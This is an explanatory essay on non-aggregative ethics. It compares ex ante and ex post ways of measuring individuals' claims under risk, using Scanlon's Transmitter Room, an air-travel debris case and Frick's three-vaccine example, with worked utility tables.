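# Judging individuals' claims by prospects or by outcomes in non-aggregative ethics

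## What a claim is, and two ways to measure it under risk

Non-aggregative ethics is a family of moral theories that settle conflicts of interest by comparing individuals' claims one at a time, rather than adding up everyone's gains and losses. A claim is a person's moral reason, on her own behalf, for or against an option. Philosophers also call a claim against an option a complaint. Roughly, the more someone would lose from an option, the stronger her complaint against it.

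The method is easy to apply when everyone knows what each option will do to whom, but in most real decisions they don't. A health ministry that approves a vaccine may know roughly how many people will react badly to it, but not who they are. A driver who sets off for work will almost certainly hurt nobody, but might hurt someone. In such cases a non-aggregative theorist has to decide how to measure people's claims. She can measure a person's claim by that person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, which is the ex ante view. Or she can look at the outcomes that the act will or may have and measure the claims of whoever suffers in them, which is the ex post view. The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case, and philosophers have argued over them since the late 1990s.

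### Why some theorists refuse to add claims up

The most developed theory of this kind is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For Scanlon, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person may object only on her own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one.

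Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's Transmitter Room example. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and lies on the floor while electric shocks cause him extreme pain. The only way to save him is to interrupt the transmission for about fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup football match. For someone who aggregates, whether to save Jones depends on the number of viewers. If the badness of his shocks is 100,000 and the badness of missing fifteen minutes of football is 1, the match should continue if there are 100,001 viewers. Even if the shocks are assigned a higher figure, a large enough audience will still outweigh them. Steuwer, like Scanlon, takes it to be clear that Jones should not suffer for the sake of the match.

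Pairwise comparison gives that answer. It identifies the strongest individual claim against each option, then selects the option against which that claim is weakest. The strongest claim against interrupting the match has a strength of 1, since no viewer loses more than her own fifteen minutes. The strongest claim against leaving Jones where he is has a strength of 100,000. The size of the audience makes no difference. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes the procedure as minimising the strongest individual complaint. Scanlon stated the idea behind it in 1982, and *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) calls it the Greater Burden Principle: it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden on you when every alternative would burden somebody else much more. A viewer who hears about Jones can therefore withdraw her objection even though she is still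 annoyed.

The usual defence of this appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not compensate for another person's loss, because no one experiences both. Rüger illustrates a strict version with a passage from C. S. Lewis. Two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x. One may say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it has a toothache of intensity 2x. It is true that nobody feels the sum, but this does not yet show that two toothaches are no worse than one.

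Refusing to aggregate also causes problems where nothing is uncertain. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Taurek, five swimmers are on one rock and a sixth is on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have equally strong claims, so comparing single claims produces a tie, and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Scanlon's solution was to let each claim on one side cancel a claim on the other, which leaves four claims in favor of saving the five. This doesn't work in a case from Derek Parfit, where one person faces a hundred years of agony and a million others each face a hundred years minus a day. Partly because of cases like these, some theorists prefer partial aggregation. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) defines this as the view that many somewhat lesser harms can outweigh a serious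 one, but no number of trivial harms can.

Another of Parfit's objections concerns what a claim is. Suppose one can spare Blue 100 days of pain, or spare each of many other people 10 days. Most people would help Blue. Now suppose that everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and one can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone 10. Blue still has the most at stake, but helping only her now seems plainly wrong to Parfit. He thinks Blue had priority in the first case because she would have been much worse off than the others. If he is right, the strength of a claim depends on how badly off a person is, as well as on how much she stands to lose. Scanlon also allows complaints that have little to do with well-being, such as that of someone who bears a burden because of her race. For the dispute about risk, it is simplest to set both complications aside and treat a claim as the amount of well-being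 at stake.

### Utility and two kinds of probability

Writers on risk measure well-being as utility. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) bases the scale on preferences between gambles. One option has higher expected utility for a person than another if and only if someone deliberating calmly, with all the pertinent information and only that person's self-interest in mind, would prefer it. For a young child, this is an ideally rational guardian. Suppose death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1. If the guardian would be indifferent between the child having a disability for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of full health and a 10 percent chance of death, the disability has utility 0.9. The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Because these utilities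 are based on preferences between gambles, they already reflect any reluctance to gamble with one's health.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave out the interest in fair treatment so that they can discuss fairness separately. Each person's preferences between gambles give her a separate scale, and they don't show that death is equally bad for everyone. Comparing claims requires a common scale, so Rüger assumes one by giving every person 10 for full health and 0 for death.

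Steuwer builds a theory on the difference between two kinds of probability. An epistemic probability, or credence, is a degree of belief that reflects what the decision-maker knows. An objective chance belongs to the process itself and would remain even if she knew every present fact. If a coin has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand, the decision-maker's credence in heads is one half, but the chance of heads is now either 1 or 0. Before a truly indeterministic process runs, an outcome can have a chance between 0 and 1, and a person who knows that chance should match her credence to it. This is David Lewis's Principal Principle. But a credence of one half doesn't imply that the outcome is still undetermined.

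Johann Frick, whose *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante view, uses epistemic probabilities throughout and argues that the distinction between these and objective chances does not affect whether a risky policy is right. Rüger, who criticises Frick on most other points, agrees, and adds that a moral theory loses much of its appeal if it depends on objective chances that may not exist.

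### Averaging first or searching first

Let uᵢ(a, s) be the utility that person i gets from option a if the world is in state s, and let p(s) be the probability of that state. Her loss in that state from a rather than an alternative b is uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s), and a negative loss is a gain. Her loss therefore depends on what she would have had under b. If a would kill someone whom b would leave with a paralysed leg, she loses a life with that disability rather than a life in full health, so her complaint against a is correspondingly weaker.

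On the ex ante measure, one first works out each person's expected loss, letting her gains in some states offset her losses in others, and then looks for the largest:

strongest ex ante claim against a = maxᵢ Σₛ p(s) · [uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s)]

On the ex post measure, one first looks for the largest individual loss in each state, counting it as zero where nobody loses, and then averages these figures over the states:

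strongest ex post claim against a = Σₛ p(s) · maxᵢ [uᵢ(b, s) − uᵢ(a, s)]

Both views average over the possible outcomes and look for the largest claim, but they take these steps in opposite orders. The order affects the result even in a simple coin flip. If the coin lands heads, Ruth loses 1 and Sam loses nothing, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. If there is no flip, nobody loses anything.

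| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Average over the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's loss | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sam's loss | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest loss in the state | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Working along the rows gives Ruth and Sam an expected loss of 0.5 each, so the strongest ex ante claim against the flip is 0.5. Working down the columns gives a loss of 1 under heads and a loss of 1 under tails, so the strongest ex post claim is 1. Steuwer complains that the usual talk of "prospects" against "outcomes" is unhelpful, since a theory that guides decisions under uncertainty cannot be about outcomes that nobody yet knows. Distinguishing the two measures by the order of the two steps answers his complaint, because we can calculate both figures before the decision.

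An example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen reports, shows how the order can determine what someone ought to do. A hundred labourers are about to till a field with one unexploded mine in it. One of them is certain to strike it, but nobody knows which. A villager who is ill could find and remove the mine, but she would get pneumonia, a loss of 1 compared with 10 for the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a one percent risk of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.1, so on the ex ante measure the villager has the strongest claim and may stay in bed. On the ex post measure, the strongest claim against her staying in bed is 10, because some labourer loses 10 in every possible state, so she ought to go out and remove the mine.

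The ex post figure is always at least as large as the ex ante figure. In any state, no person's loss exceeds the largest loss in that state, so no person's average loss exceeds the average of the largest losses. The two figures are equal when there is no uncertainty, because there is only one state to average over. The measures also give the same verdicts when only one person has anything at stake. The figures diverge when different people lose in different states, and the gap grows as more people share the risk of a harm that only one of them will suffer.

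The ex post claim in the coin flip has strength 1, but it is not obvious whose claim it is, because neither Ruth nor Sam faces more than an even chance of loss. Frick thinks the ex post theorist covertly reintroduces aggregation, now across possible worlds, by letting the certainty that someone will lose strengthen the complaint of whoever does. Rüger replies that this is unlike adding up headaches, because one real person bears the whole loss whether the coin lands heads or tails. Both points seem fair. The ex post figure combines different people's risks, but it never adds together the harms that different people suffer in the same outcome.

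### Variants of both measures

Authors do not all calculate the ex ante claim in the same way. Suikkanen has each person multiply the possible burdens by their likelihoods and add up the products, and he lets her discount possible benefits as well as harms. Rüger sometimes calls the claim a function of expected value, and sometimes describes it as the complaint against certain harm, discounted by the unlikelihood of the harm. The second description does not mention offsetting gains. The two methods give the same result when the risky option has no upside for the person, as in the coin flip above, but can differ when it has one. Suppose option a gives Ruth an even chance of losing 1 and an even chance of gaining 0.8, while under option b Sam is certain to lose 0.3. If we subtract Ruth's expected gain from her expected loss, her claim against a is 0.1 and Sam's claim against b is 0.3, so we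 should choose a. If we discount the harm alone, Ruth's complaint against a is 0.5, which is more than both Sam's 0.3 and her own missed chance of a gain (0.4), so we should choose b.

A second difference is when prospects are assessed. The formulas use prospects as they stand when someone has to act, and by then Jones is already on the floor, with a claim at full strength. Suikkanen describes ex ante contractualists as assessing a principle before anyone has adopted it. At that point Jones's accident has not yet happened, and each person is far more likely to end up watching football than lying in a transmitter room, so a rule against interrupting matches could be in everyone's interest. A theorist who assesses principles this early gives up the verdict that made the theory attractive. She also comes close to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a device in which people choose principles without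 knowing who they are. Scanlon does not use this device, and his contractors know their own circumstances.

Steuwer's variant, objective ex ante contractualism, depends on the distinction between the two kinds of probability. Suppose the coin has landed before the decision, but nobody has looked. Frick would still give Ruth and Sam a claim of 0.5 each. For Steuwer, there is already a definite person who will bear the loss, and she can object to a 100 percent chance of harm even though nobody knows who she is. Her claim is 1, as it would be ex post. If the coin has not yet been tossed, and the toss is truly chancy, there is no such person yet, so Ruth and Sam each have a claim of 0.5.

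Ex post views vary at least as much. Reibetanz Moreau counts the victim's complaint in full only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that this certainty cannot make an important moral difference, because the coin might land on its edge. Suppose this happens once in ten thousand tosses and nobody is then harmed. Harm is no longer certain, so we must use Ruth's and Sam's individual expected losses, and the strongest claim drops from 1 to just under 0.5. On the averaging formula it drops only to 0.9999, which is surely closer to the truth.

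The closest principle to that formula in the literature is Ex Post Discounting, which Steuwer proposes on behalf of ex post theorists. One ranks everyone in each possible outcome by the strength of their complaints. "The worst-off person" is whoever ranks first, who may be a different individual in different outcomes, and one discounts her complaint by the probability that she will escape harm. One can do the same for the second worst-off person, the third and so on, whose complaints the formula leaves out. Steuwer borrows an example from Victor Tadros in which one option is certain to kill exactly one person, while the other has a 75 percent chance of killing at least one person, including a 25 percent chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one either way. The second option is better if only the worst-off person's complaint counts, because that complaint has a weight of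 0.75 rather than 1. But the second option also exposes a second worst-off person to a risk of 0.25, and an ex post theorist has to decide whether that counts.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not use an average in the cases that interest them most. They ask which option one would rightly prefer in each state if one knew that state to be actual. If the answer is the same in every state, they choose that option.

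### Who holds which view

Scanlon first took the ex post view because, as Suikkanen reports, people's prospects can make a terrible rule look acceptable. Under one such rule, doctors would pick a tiny minority at random and subject them to painful and dangerous experiments against their will. Each person's risk of selection is minute and the medical benefits might reach everybody, so nobody has a complaint ex ante, yet the rule is monstrous. An ex ante theorist can reply that someone has to carry the rule out. Once a particular woman has been selected and the doctors come for her, her prospects are dreadful and her claim against what they are about to do is at full strength. The example is therefore a stronger objection to judging rules by prospects than to judging single acts that way.

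Scanlon changed his mind in a 2013 reply to Zofia Stemplowska, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. Suikkanen thinks he endorsed the ex ante view outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him, less specifically, among the contractualists who now favour either that view or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post views.

Rahul Kumar, Aaron James and Frick also defend the ex ante view. Frick's main argument for it rests on ex ante Pareto, the principle that one should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option does. Reibetanz Moreau, Michael Otsuka, Sune Holm and Rüger take the ex post side, as in effect do Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who reject ex ante Pareto. Suikkanen wants people to be able to object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they have had to live under. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks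 we should not look for a single model of risk, and reserves the ex ante model for cases in which the affected people's claims do not conflict when the agent has to act. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects to the probabilistic ex ante approach because people differ in how much risk they will accept, and some could reasonably reject whatever threshold it sets. In 2025 Rüger published a further article on the dispute, *Contractualism and Risk*, in Philosophy Compass, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, criticised the ex ante view over compensation for the victims of useful but risky activities.

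James put the choice as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists judge claims only ex ante, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. If they admit ex post objections instead, they find it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. James is right about the first problem in one kind of case. When everybody has the same prospects, each person's expected loss is the expected total divided by the number of people, so the option that minimizes the strongest claim is also the one that a utilitarian would pick.

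## Air travel, driving and the objection that judging by outcomes forbids too much

Ashford (2003) complained before James did that ex post claims make ordinary public risks hard to justify. *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* argues that contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could practically bring about, whereas a plausible utilitarianism would demand much less in better circumstances. One of Ashford's examples is air travel. Planes occasionally shed parts in flight, and sooner or later a part will hit somebody on the ground. If that person's injury counts in full, nobody's interest in flying seems large enough to outweigh it. The same goes for driving and building bridges. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, Ashford says that avoiding everything that puts a bystander at some remote risk would be "extremely burdensome".

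### The argument and a worked example

The argument against the ex post view has five premises:

1. People fly so much that flying is practically certain to cause somebody on the ground a severe injury.
2. That person's claim counts at full strength, even though nobody knows in advance who she will be.
3. Nobody who has to give up flying loses as much as she does.
4. Smaller losses to different people don't add up to a claim stronger than hers.
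5. It is wrong to allow an activity if the strongest individual claim against allowing it exceeds the strongest individual claim against banning it.

It follows that it is wrong to allow flying, along with the many everyday activities that share these features. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Fried borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this result, in which someone could veto virtually anything. Ex ante contractualists find that absurd and conclude that the unknown victim's claim should not count at full strength.

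The replies are easier to test on a version of the case with numbers. Endörfer, developing an example of Rahul Kumar's, imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and do not benefit from aviation. Each has a one in a million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, is hit and loses an arm. Suppose that losing an arm is a loss of 100, that dying is a loss of 1,000, and that a life without flying would be a loss of 1 for each of 50 million passengers. We should then expect about ten residents to lose an arm. If the accidents are independent, the probability that at least one resident will is 99.995 percent.

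| | Strongest ex ante claim against it | Strongest ex post claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing flights | 0.0001 (any resident) | almost 100 (whoever loses an arm) |
| Banning flights | 1 (any passenger) | 1 (any passenger) |

So the ex ante view allows the flights and the ex post view bans them, just as the objection predicts.

Endörfer thinks the ex post theorist need only worry about foreseeable harms. He counts a harm as foreseeable when each of n people faces a risk of roughly 1/n, and he takes this to mean that somebody is nearly certain to suffer it, but if the risks are independent, the probability is only about 63 percent. Jeb and his neighbours face ten times the risk that the 1/n standard requires, so this error doesn't affect their case.

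The scale of the activity does matter, though, because one car trip will almost certainly hurt nobody, while a whole country's driving will certainly kill people. Fried criticises the philosopher James Lenman for using this difference to hold governments to a stricter standard than individuals. Lenman's reasoning suggests that a driver considering what she owes to others might go at 40 miles an hour, while a government deciding what to require of everyone should set the limit at 25. Fried replies that both are considering the same conduct, with the same risks, described in two ways.

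### Taking precautions

Scanlon addresses this difficulty in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He argues that people may expose others to a risk of serious harm as long as they take reasonable precautions, because any stricter rule would be "too confining". He compares Jones, the man in the transmitter room, with workers building new transmission towers. The towers will give many viewers a better picture, but some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon thinks we may still build them, provided the builders take adequate care and the workers consent to the risk. He says the builders would only be failing to prevent accidents, whereas people who leave Jones where he is withhold aid from someone who needs it.

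Fried doesn't think this contrast matters so much, since nobody wants harm to come to Jones or the workers. In her view, the real difference is that we know what will happen to Jones but not to any particular worker. But we can foresee that some workers will get hurt, and we could avoid that too by not building the towers. Calling the injuries accidental doesn't settle whether avoiding them is worth giving up the towers.

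Jeb's case supports her view. Suppose inspections have already cut each resident's risk from five in a million to one in a million, and no further inspection would help. About ten residents will still lose an arm, though most people would call this reasonable care. The only remaining precaution is to ground the planes, which would impose a loss of 1 on each passenger and spare somebody a loss of 100. If pairwise comparison justified the inspections, it also justifies grounding the planes. To require only the inspections, Scanlon needs another standard of reasonable care. The obvious candidate is the combined loss of 50 million passengers, but he can't use that without aggregating. He can't appeal to consent either, since Jeb never agreed to anything.

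He has a better defence available. Under a principle against ever endangering anybody, a person could hardly leave the house. That might well be worse for her than losing an arm, so she could reject the principle on her own behalf, without mentioning anyone else's losses. This seems right, but it only rules out banning all risky activities at once. If a principle bans flying but allows driving and cooking, her loss is 1 again. On this defence, she has no objection to a ban on flying until her losses from other bans are already nearly as bad as losing an arm.

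### When the people at risk don't benefit

James's solution is to assess claims ex ante. Otherwise, he says, "complaints of death will always carry the day". His example is the rule that lets ambulances ignore normal traffic laws. The rule makes everybody slightly more likely to be killed by an ambulance, but everybody may well need to reach a hospital quickly one day. James thinks the rule is justified because it improves each person's own prospects, so we don't have to appeal to the reduction in total deaths.

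Driving in general is similar, since most people endangered by cars also travel in them, or at least buy things that arrive by road. But Jeb gets no benefit from flights and they put him in slight danger, so they make his prospects worse. Frick calls cases like this "competitive at the ex ante stage", meaning that people's interests already conflict before anyone knows the outcome. In the simplest version, one group gets all the benefits and a separate group bears all the risk.

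James's explanation of the ambulance rule therefore does not carry over to Jeb. The ex ante view still allows the flights, but for a different reason. Jeb's expected loss is ten thousand times smaller than a passenger's. He has to accept a worse prospect for the sake of other people, which may be fair, since most of us accept slight risks from our neighbours' activities every day.

It is harder to accept that the number of passengers makes no difference. Suppose the same planes carried only one passenger in total. Her claim against a ban would still be 1, and each resident's claim against the flights would still be 0.0001. On the ex ante view, about ten people may lose an arm so that one person can go on holiday. A utilitarian would ground the planes because the expected loss is 1,000 and the gain is 1. An ex post theorist would ground them too, so in cases like this the ex ante view can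 be the most permissive of the three.

### What a ban would cost

Holm points out that activities such as aviation also save lives, which challenges the assumption that nobody would lose as much from a ban as Jeb loses from the flights. Suppose one patient would die under a ban because no air ambulance could reach her. Her claim against the ban is 1,000, ten times Jeb's claim against the flights, so even an ex post theorist should permit the flights.

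If the debris kills people too, the strongest claims on both sides are equal and the theorist needs a way to break ties. Endörfer illustrates one with James's ambulance example. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one person, while ambulances that keep to the limit will leave two patients to die. The first patient's claim balances that of the person who would be run over, but the second patient can complain that slowing the ambulances down gives her life no weight. Endörfer therefore thinks, despite what James says, that total deaths matter here. If ambulances killed more people than they saved, we would surely reconsider the rule that lets them speed.

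Holm's point is a good one, but on its own it justifies only emergency flights, because we could allow those and ban the rest. Endörfer notes that nobody thinks an ambulance should run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold, and most air travel is closer to that than to an emergency. If we allow holiday flights as well as emergency flights, each holidaymaker gets a benefit of 1 and somebody loses an arm. The case for holiday flights would be stronger if air ambulances couldn't operate without the airports and mechanics that tourists pay for, but that would need evidence.

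Suikkanen, who also keeps the ex post perspective, builds on the same idea. He borrows an example from Lenman, in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, to show that people can object to risks as well as harms. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones put him in serious danger. If it does fire, Smith has that objection and a much stronger one. Suikkanen adds the two objections together. This isn't the kind of aggregation that contractualists reject, because both objections belong to the same person.

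Applied to aviation, his argument is that banning flights would cause some people the same kinds of harm that flights cause, while also exposing people to greater risks. Suppose that without planes everybody had a three in a million chance of losing an arm because a specialist surgeon couldn't arrive in time. Somebody loses an arm whether or not we allow flights. But the person who loses one under the ban has also lived with three times Jeb's risk, so her combined objection is stronger than his. This holds even if Jeb would never send for the surgeon.

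Combining objections to risks and outcomes still doesn't help the holidaymakers unless risks count for a great deal. Suikkanen treats a certain harm as a risk with a probability of 1, and he does not fix how much risks count. Suppose an objection to a risk is w times the expected loss. Jeb's combined objection to holiday flights is then 100 + 0.0001w, and a passenger's combined objection to a ban on them is 1 + w. The passenger has the stronger objection only if w is greater than about 99, which means that facing the certain loss of one's holidays would have to be about 99 times as objectionable as actually losing them.

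Suikkanen might not mind, since he argues that some version of his view will match the right verdicts in such cases, whatever they turn out to be. If w is zero, his view is an ordinary ex post view, and as w increases, its verdicts approach those of the ex ante view. This flexibility protects the view from counterexamples, but Suikkanen doesn't say how large w should be, and we have to decide whether the flights are acceptable before we can choose it.

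### Whether accepting ordinary risks means aggregating

Fried thinks the search for a middle way is bound to fail. Her diagnosis, that the ex ante view "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much", matches James's dilemma. Every useful activity that endangers people forces us to trade some people's safety against others' freedom to act. She argues that we can do that only by letting many small benefits justify a risk of serious harm to one person, which is what contractualists set out to avoid.

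Many of them try to avoid the objection by treating harms that are certain to occur differently from risks. Fried denies that they differ in kind. If someone points a loaded gun at your head and pulls the trigger, the gun might still misfire, or a metal plate in your skull might deflect the bullet. At the other extreme, a flu vaccine that kills one in a million people poses a tiny risk to each person, but if ten million people get it, we should expect ten deaths.

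Fried also discusses two cases from Frances Kamm. A town is deciding whether to let its ambulance speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks it may, but she thinks it may not commit the driver in advance never to brake for a pedestrian, even if braking would lead to five patients' deaths. Once a particular pedestrian is in the road, running the risk is no longer in his interest, whatever he agreed to earlier. Fried replies that the cases differ only in timing. If we ask people before they know their fates, they will choose whatever saves more lives, and if we ask them once they know, somebody will always refuse. In her view, contractualists ask whenever someone has to act and rely on whatever people happen to know by then. She suspects that we react to the second case out of horror at killing someone we can see.

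In Jeb's case, Fried would be right that the ex ante view and aggregation recommend the same thing if all ten million residents also flew. But the recommendations can differ when the passengers and the residents are separate groups, as the plane with one passenger shows. This is because an ex ante theorist never adds one passenger's claim to another's. Fried accepts that uneven risks can give contractualists a real alternative to aggregation, but she thinks such cases are exceptional where bodily harm is concerned. She also suspects that contractualists would back down if the loss to society were great enough. Endörfer thinks that many real practices have separate winners and losers. Fried seems closer to the truth about road traffic, but a village beside a large airport may well look more like Endörfer's example.

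Fried also grants that contractualists may rank options as aggregationists do but for a different reason, and that this difference matters. So even when the two agree on a verdict, an ex ante theorist can say that she justified the risk to each person separately. She has a harder time saying this to Jeb, whose prospects got worse.

### Paying the victims

Fried sets compensation aside as a separate question, but Kumar thinks a principle that allows commercial aviation must require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. Endörfer agrees that victims should receive compensation, but he argues that the ex ante view can't explain why.

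Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. One scheme guarantees that sum to everyone who loses an arm and pays nothing to anyone else. Another pays every resident 50 cents in advance and nothing more to anyone the debris hits. Each scheme should cost about $5 million and has an expected value of 50 cents to a resident. Someone who cares only about expected money has no reason to prefer the guarantee, and she would trade it for a payment of $1. When the debris hits Jeb, he has already received his dollar, and on the ex ante view nobody owes him any compensation. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

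The natural reply is that real people would insist on the guarantee, for the same reason that they buy insurance. Endörfer answers that they would still give it up for a large enough payment, such as $10,000, and that each contributor's share of the extra cost might often be small. But at $10,000, the total would be $100 billion, or $2,000 per passenger, compared with 10 cents for the guarantee.

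He doesn't need such a large sum. Suppose residents regard $5 as a fair exchange for the guarantee, and the airlines offer them $10. This costs each of the 50 million passengers $2 instead of 10 cents. Each resident is $5 better off and each passenger is $1.90 worse off, so if a dollar matters equally to everyone, the ex ante view favours the payment. With only ten million passengers, each would be $9.50 worse off, and the view would favour the guarantee. Whether Jeb gets anything for his arm would then depend on how many people share the cost, which is not much of an improvement. Yunmeng Cai argues that a guarantee would relieve people's fear. Endörfer makes a similar reply to her, that we could add a little to the advance payment to make up for the fear as well.

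Ex ante theorists can also say that we have a duty to help people in serious trouble, whether or not anyone has wronged them. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty only requires us to stop the bleeding and drive Jeb to a hospital, it still lets us leave him without a good prosthesis or an income, which is callous. If it requires help worth $500,000, an ex post theorist can also assume that Jeb will get that help. His final loss is then zero, so she can allow the flights too.

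The ex ante theorist should probably choose generous help. Once Jeb is lying in his field, his need is no longer a matter of chance. Helping him costs each passenger about a cent, and his claim to help is far stronger than anyone's claim to keep that cent. Someone who agrees with Kamm about the pedestrian should also deny that Jeb's earlier dollar cancels this claim. So the ex ante view need not be callous. But Endörfer is right that if the ex ante theorist gives this answer, the ex post view no longer forbids too much in cases where money can make up for an injury.

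Compensation can't justify every risky act. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims it at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once and pays for any damage. Supporters of either view can condemn this as a way of treating people, regardless of the expected loss. Compensation for a risky activity may also cost so much that the people who would have to pay can object to allowing the activity at all.

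Most importantly, compensation can't help someone who has died. If the debris kills Jeb, his claim is 1,000 and no payment can reduce it. The ex post view therefore still forbids the flights, unless banning them would lead to other people's deaths. Endörfer accepts this and says that perhaps we shouldn't route flights over people's homes or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill. His position is consistent, and he finds it less callous than letting people die for comparatively minor benefits. But he has to concede Ashford's point about holiday flights and about driving for pleasure.

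## Frick's vaccination case and the argument for judging by prospects

Jeb can say that the flights were never in his interest. Frick's main argument for the ex ante view uses a case in which nobody can say this, because the risky option improves everyone's prospects. The argument appears in his *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), subtitled "How to count the numbers without aggregating".

### Three vaccines

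In Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus still paralyses one of each child's legs for good.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health. Otherwise it does nothing and the child dies. Whether it works for one child has no bearing on whether it works for another.
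- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health and does nothing for the other 1,000. We already know who those children are, because the vaccine fails in anyone with a certain genotype.

Frick calls the children who would die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who would die under Vaccine 3 "doomed". He presents each of these vaccines in a separate case, with Vaccine 1 as the alternative, while Rüger presents all three together.

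We should expect 1,000 deaths under Vaccine 2, the same as under Vaccine 3. The actual number will almost certainly lie between 900 and 1,100. The probability that every child survives is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is a decimal point followed by 434 zeros and a 3, so for practical purposes we know that some children will die.

Rüger puts life with one paralysed leg at 8 on his scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health). Vaccine 1 gives every child 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives every child an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. Vaccine 3 gives 10 to most children and 0 to the doomed. The table shows the strongest claims in each pairwise comparison of the vaccines. The ex post figures for Vaccine 2 are slightly rounded.

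| Choice | Strongest ex ante claims | Ex ante verdict | Strongest ex post claims | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 against 1, none against 2 | Vaccine 2 | 2 against 1, 8 against 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 against 1, 8 against 3 | Vaccine 1 | 2 against 1, 8 against 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 against 2, 9.99 against 3 | Vaccine 2 | 10 against each | Tie |

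In the first row, each child can expect 1.99 more from Vaccine 2 than from Vaccine 1, so nobody has an ex ante claim against Vaccine 2. But under Vaccine 2, some child will almost certainly die who would have lived with a paralysed leg under Vaccine 1. She loses 8, while no child loses more than 2 under Vaccine 1. In the second row there is no uncertainty, so the two measures give the same result. Rüger thinks Frick overlooks that the doomed children lose 8 here rather than 10, though the correction doesn't affect the verdict.

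The ex ante view therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. The ex post view ranks Vaccine 1 first and the other two equally. A utilitarian calculates a total of 8 million for Vaccine 1 and 9.99 million for each of the others, so she ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally, above Vaccine 1. Frick can thus agree with the utilitarian that a small risk to everyone is better than a million paralysed legs, while denying that we may sacrifice 1,000 known children for the same purpose.

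### One child at a time

Suppose the virus threatens only one child, Ann. It is hard to see what we could go by other than her interests. Vaccine 2 is better for her, because 9.99 is more than 8, so we should give it to her. Now suppose the virus also threatens a second child, Ben. His odds are the same as Ann's and his result doesn't affect hers, so we should give him Vaccine 2 as well, and giving it to both takes nothing from either. The same reasoning applies to each additional child, up to the millionth.

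No child's interest conflicts with another's at any stage, so a non-aggregative theorist has no competing claims to compare. Every child has a reason on her own behalf to want Vaccine 2. An objector can't appeal to the inequality between the children who live and the children who die unless some child has a personal complaint about it. Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is the only choice we can justify to everyone.

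Rüger imagines telling each child, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." We couldn't say that to any child if we had chosen Vaccine 1. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive", but he rejects it. He notes that Tom Dougherty and Caspar Hare have made similar arguments.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact utilities. Because the scale comes from preferences between gambles, a utility of 8 means that Ann's guardian would accept up to a 20 percent risk of her death to save her leg. Few parents would accept that much risk, but even for a parent who would accept at most 1 percent, which puts life with a paralysed leg at 9.9, Vaccine 2 is still better.

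The utilities matter more if we make Vaccine 2 less reliable. If it failed 19 percent of the time, Ann's expected utility would be 8.1, which is still more than 8. The same argument would then imply that we should let about 190,000 children die so that the rest could keep the use of a leg. That sounds monstrous, but taking a 19 percent risk of death also sounds like a terrible choice for Ann alone, so perhaps 8 is too low a utility for life without the use of a leg. If we raise it to 9.9, the argument works only for failure rates below 1 percent. It would still justify nearly 10,000 deaths, and an ex ante theorist has to accept that.

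### Whether what is right for each child is right for all

What is good for each person separately can be bad for everyone together. Each spectator at a football match would see better by standing up, but if they all stand, they block the view of the people behind them, so nobody sees any better and everyone's legs get tired. Vaccine 2, by contrast, works just as well for Ann whether or not Ben gets it. Anyone who thinks the argument fails for a million children has to find something else that changes as the group grows.

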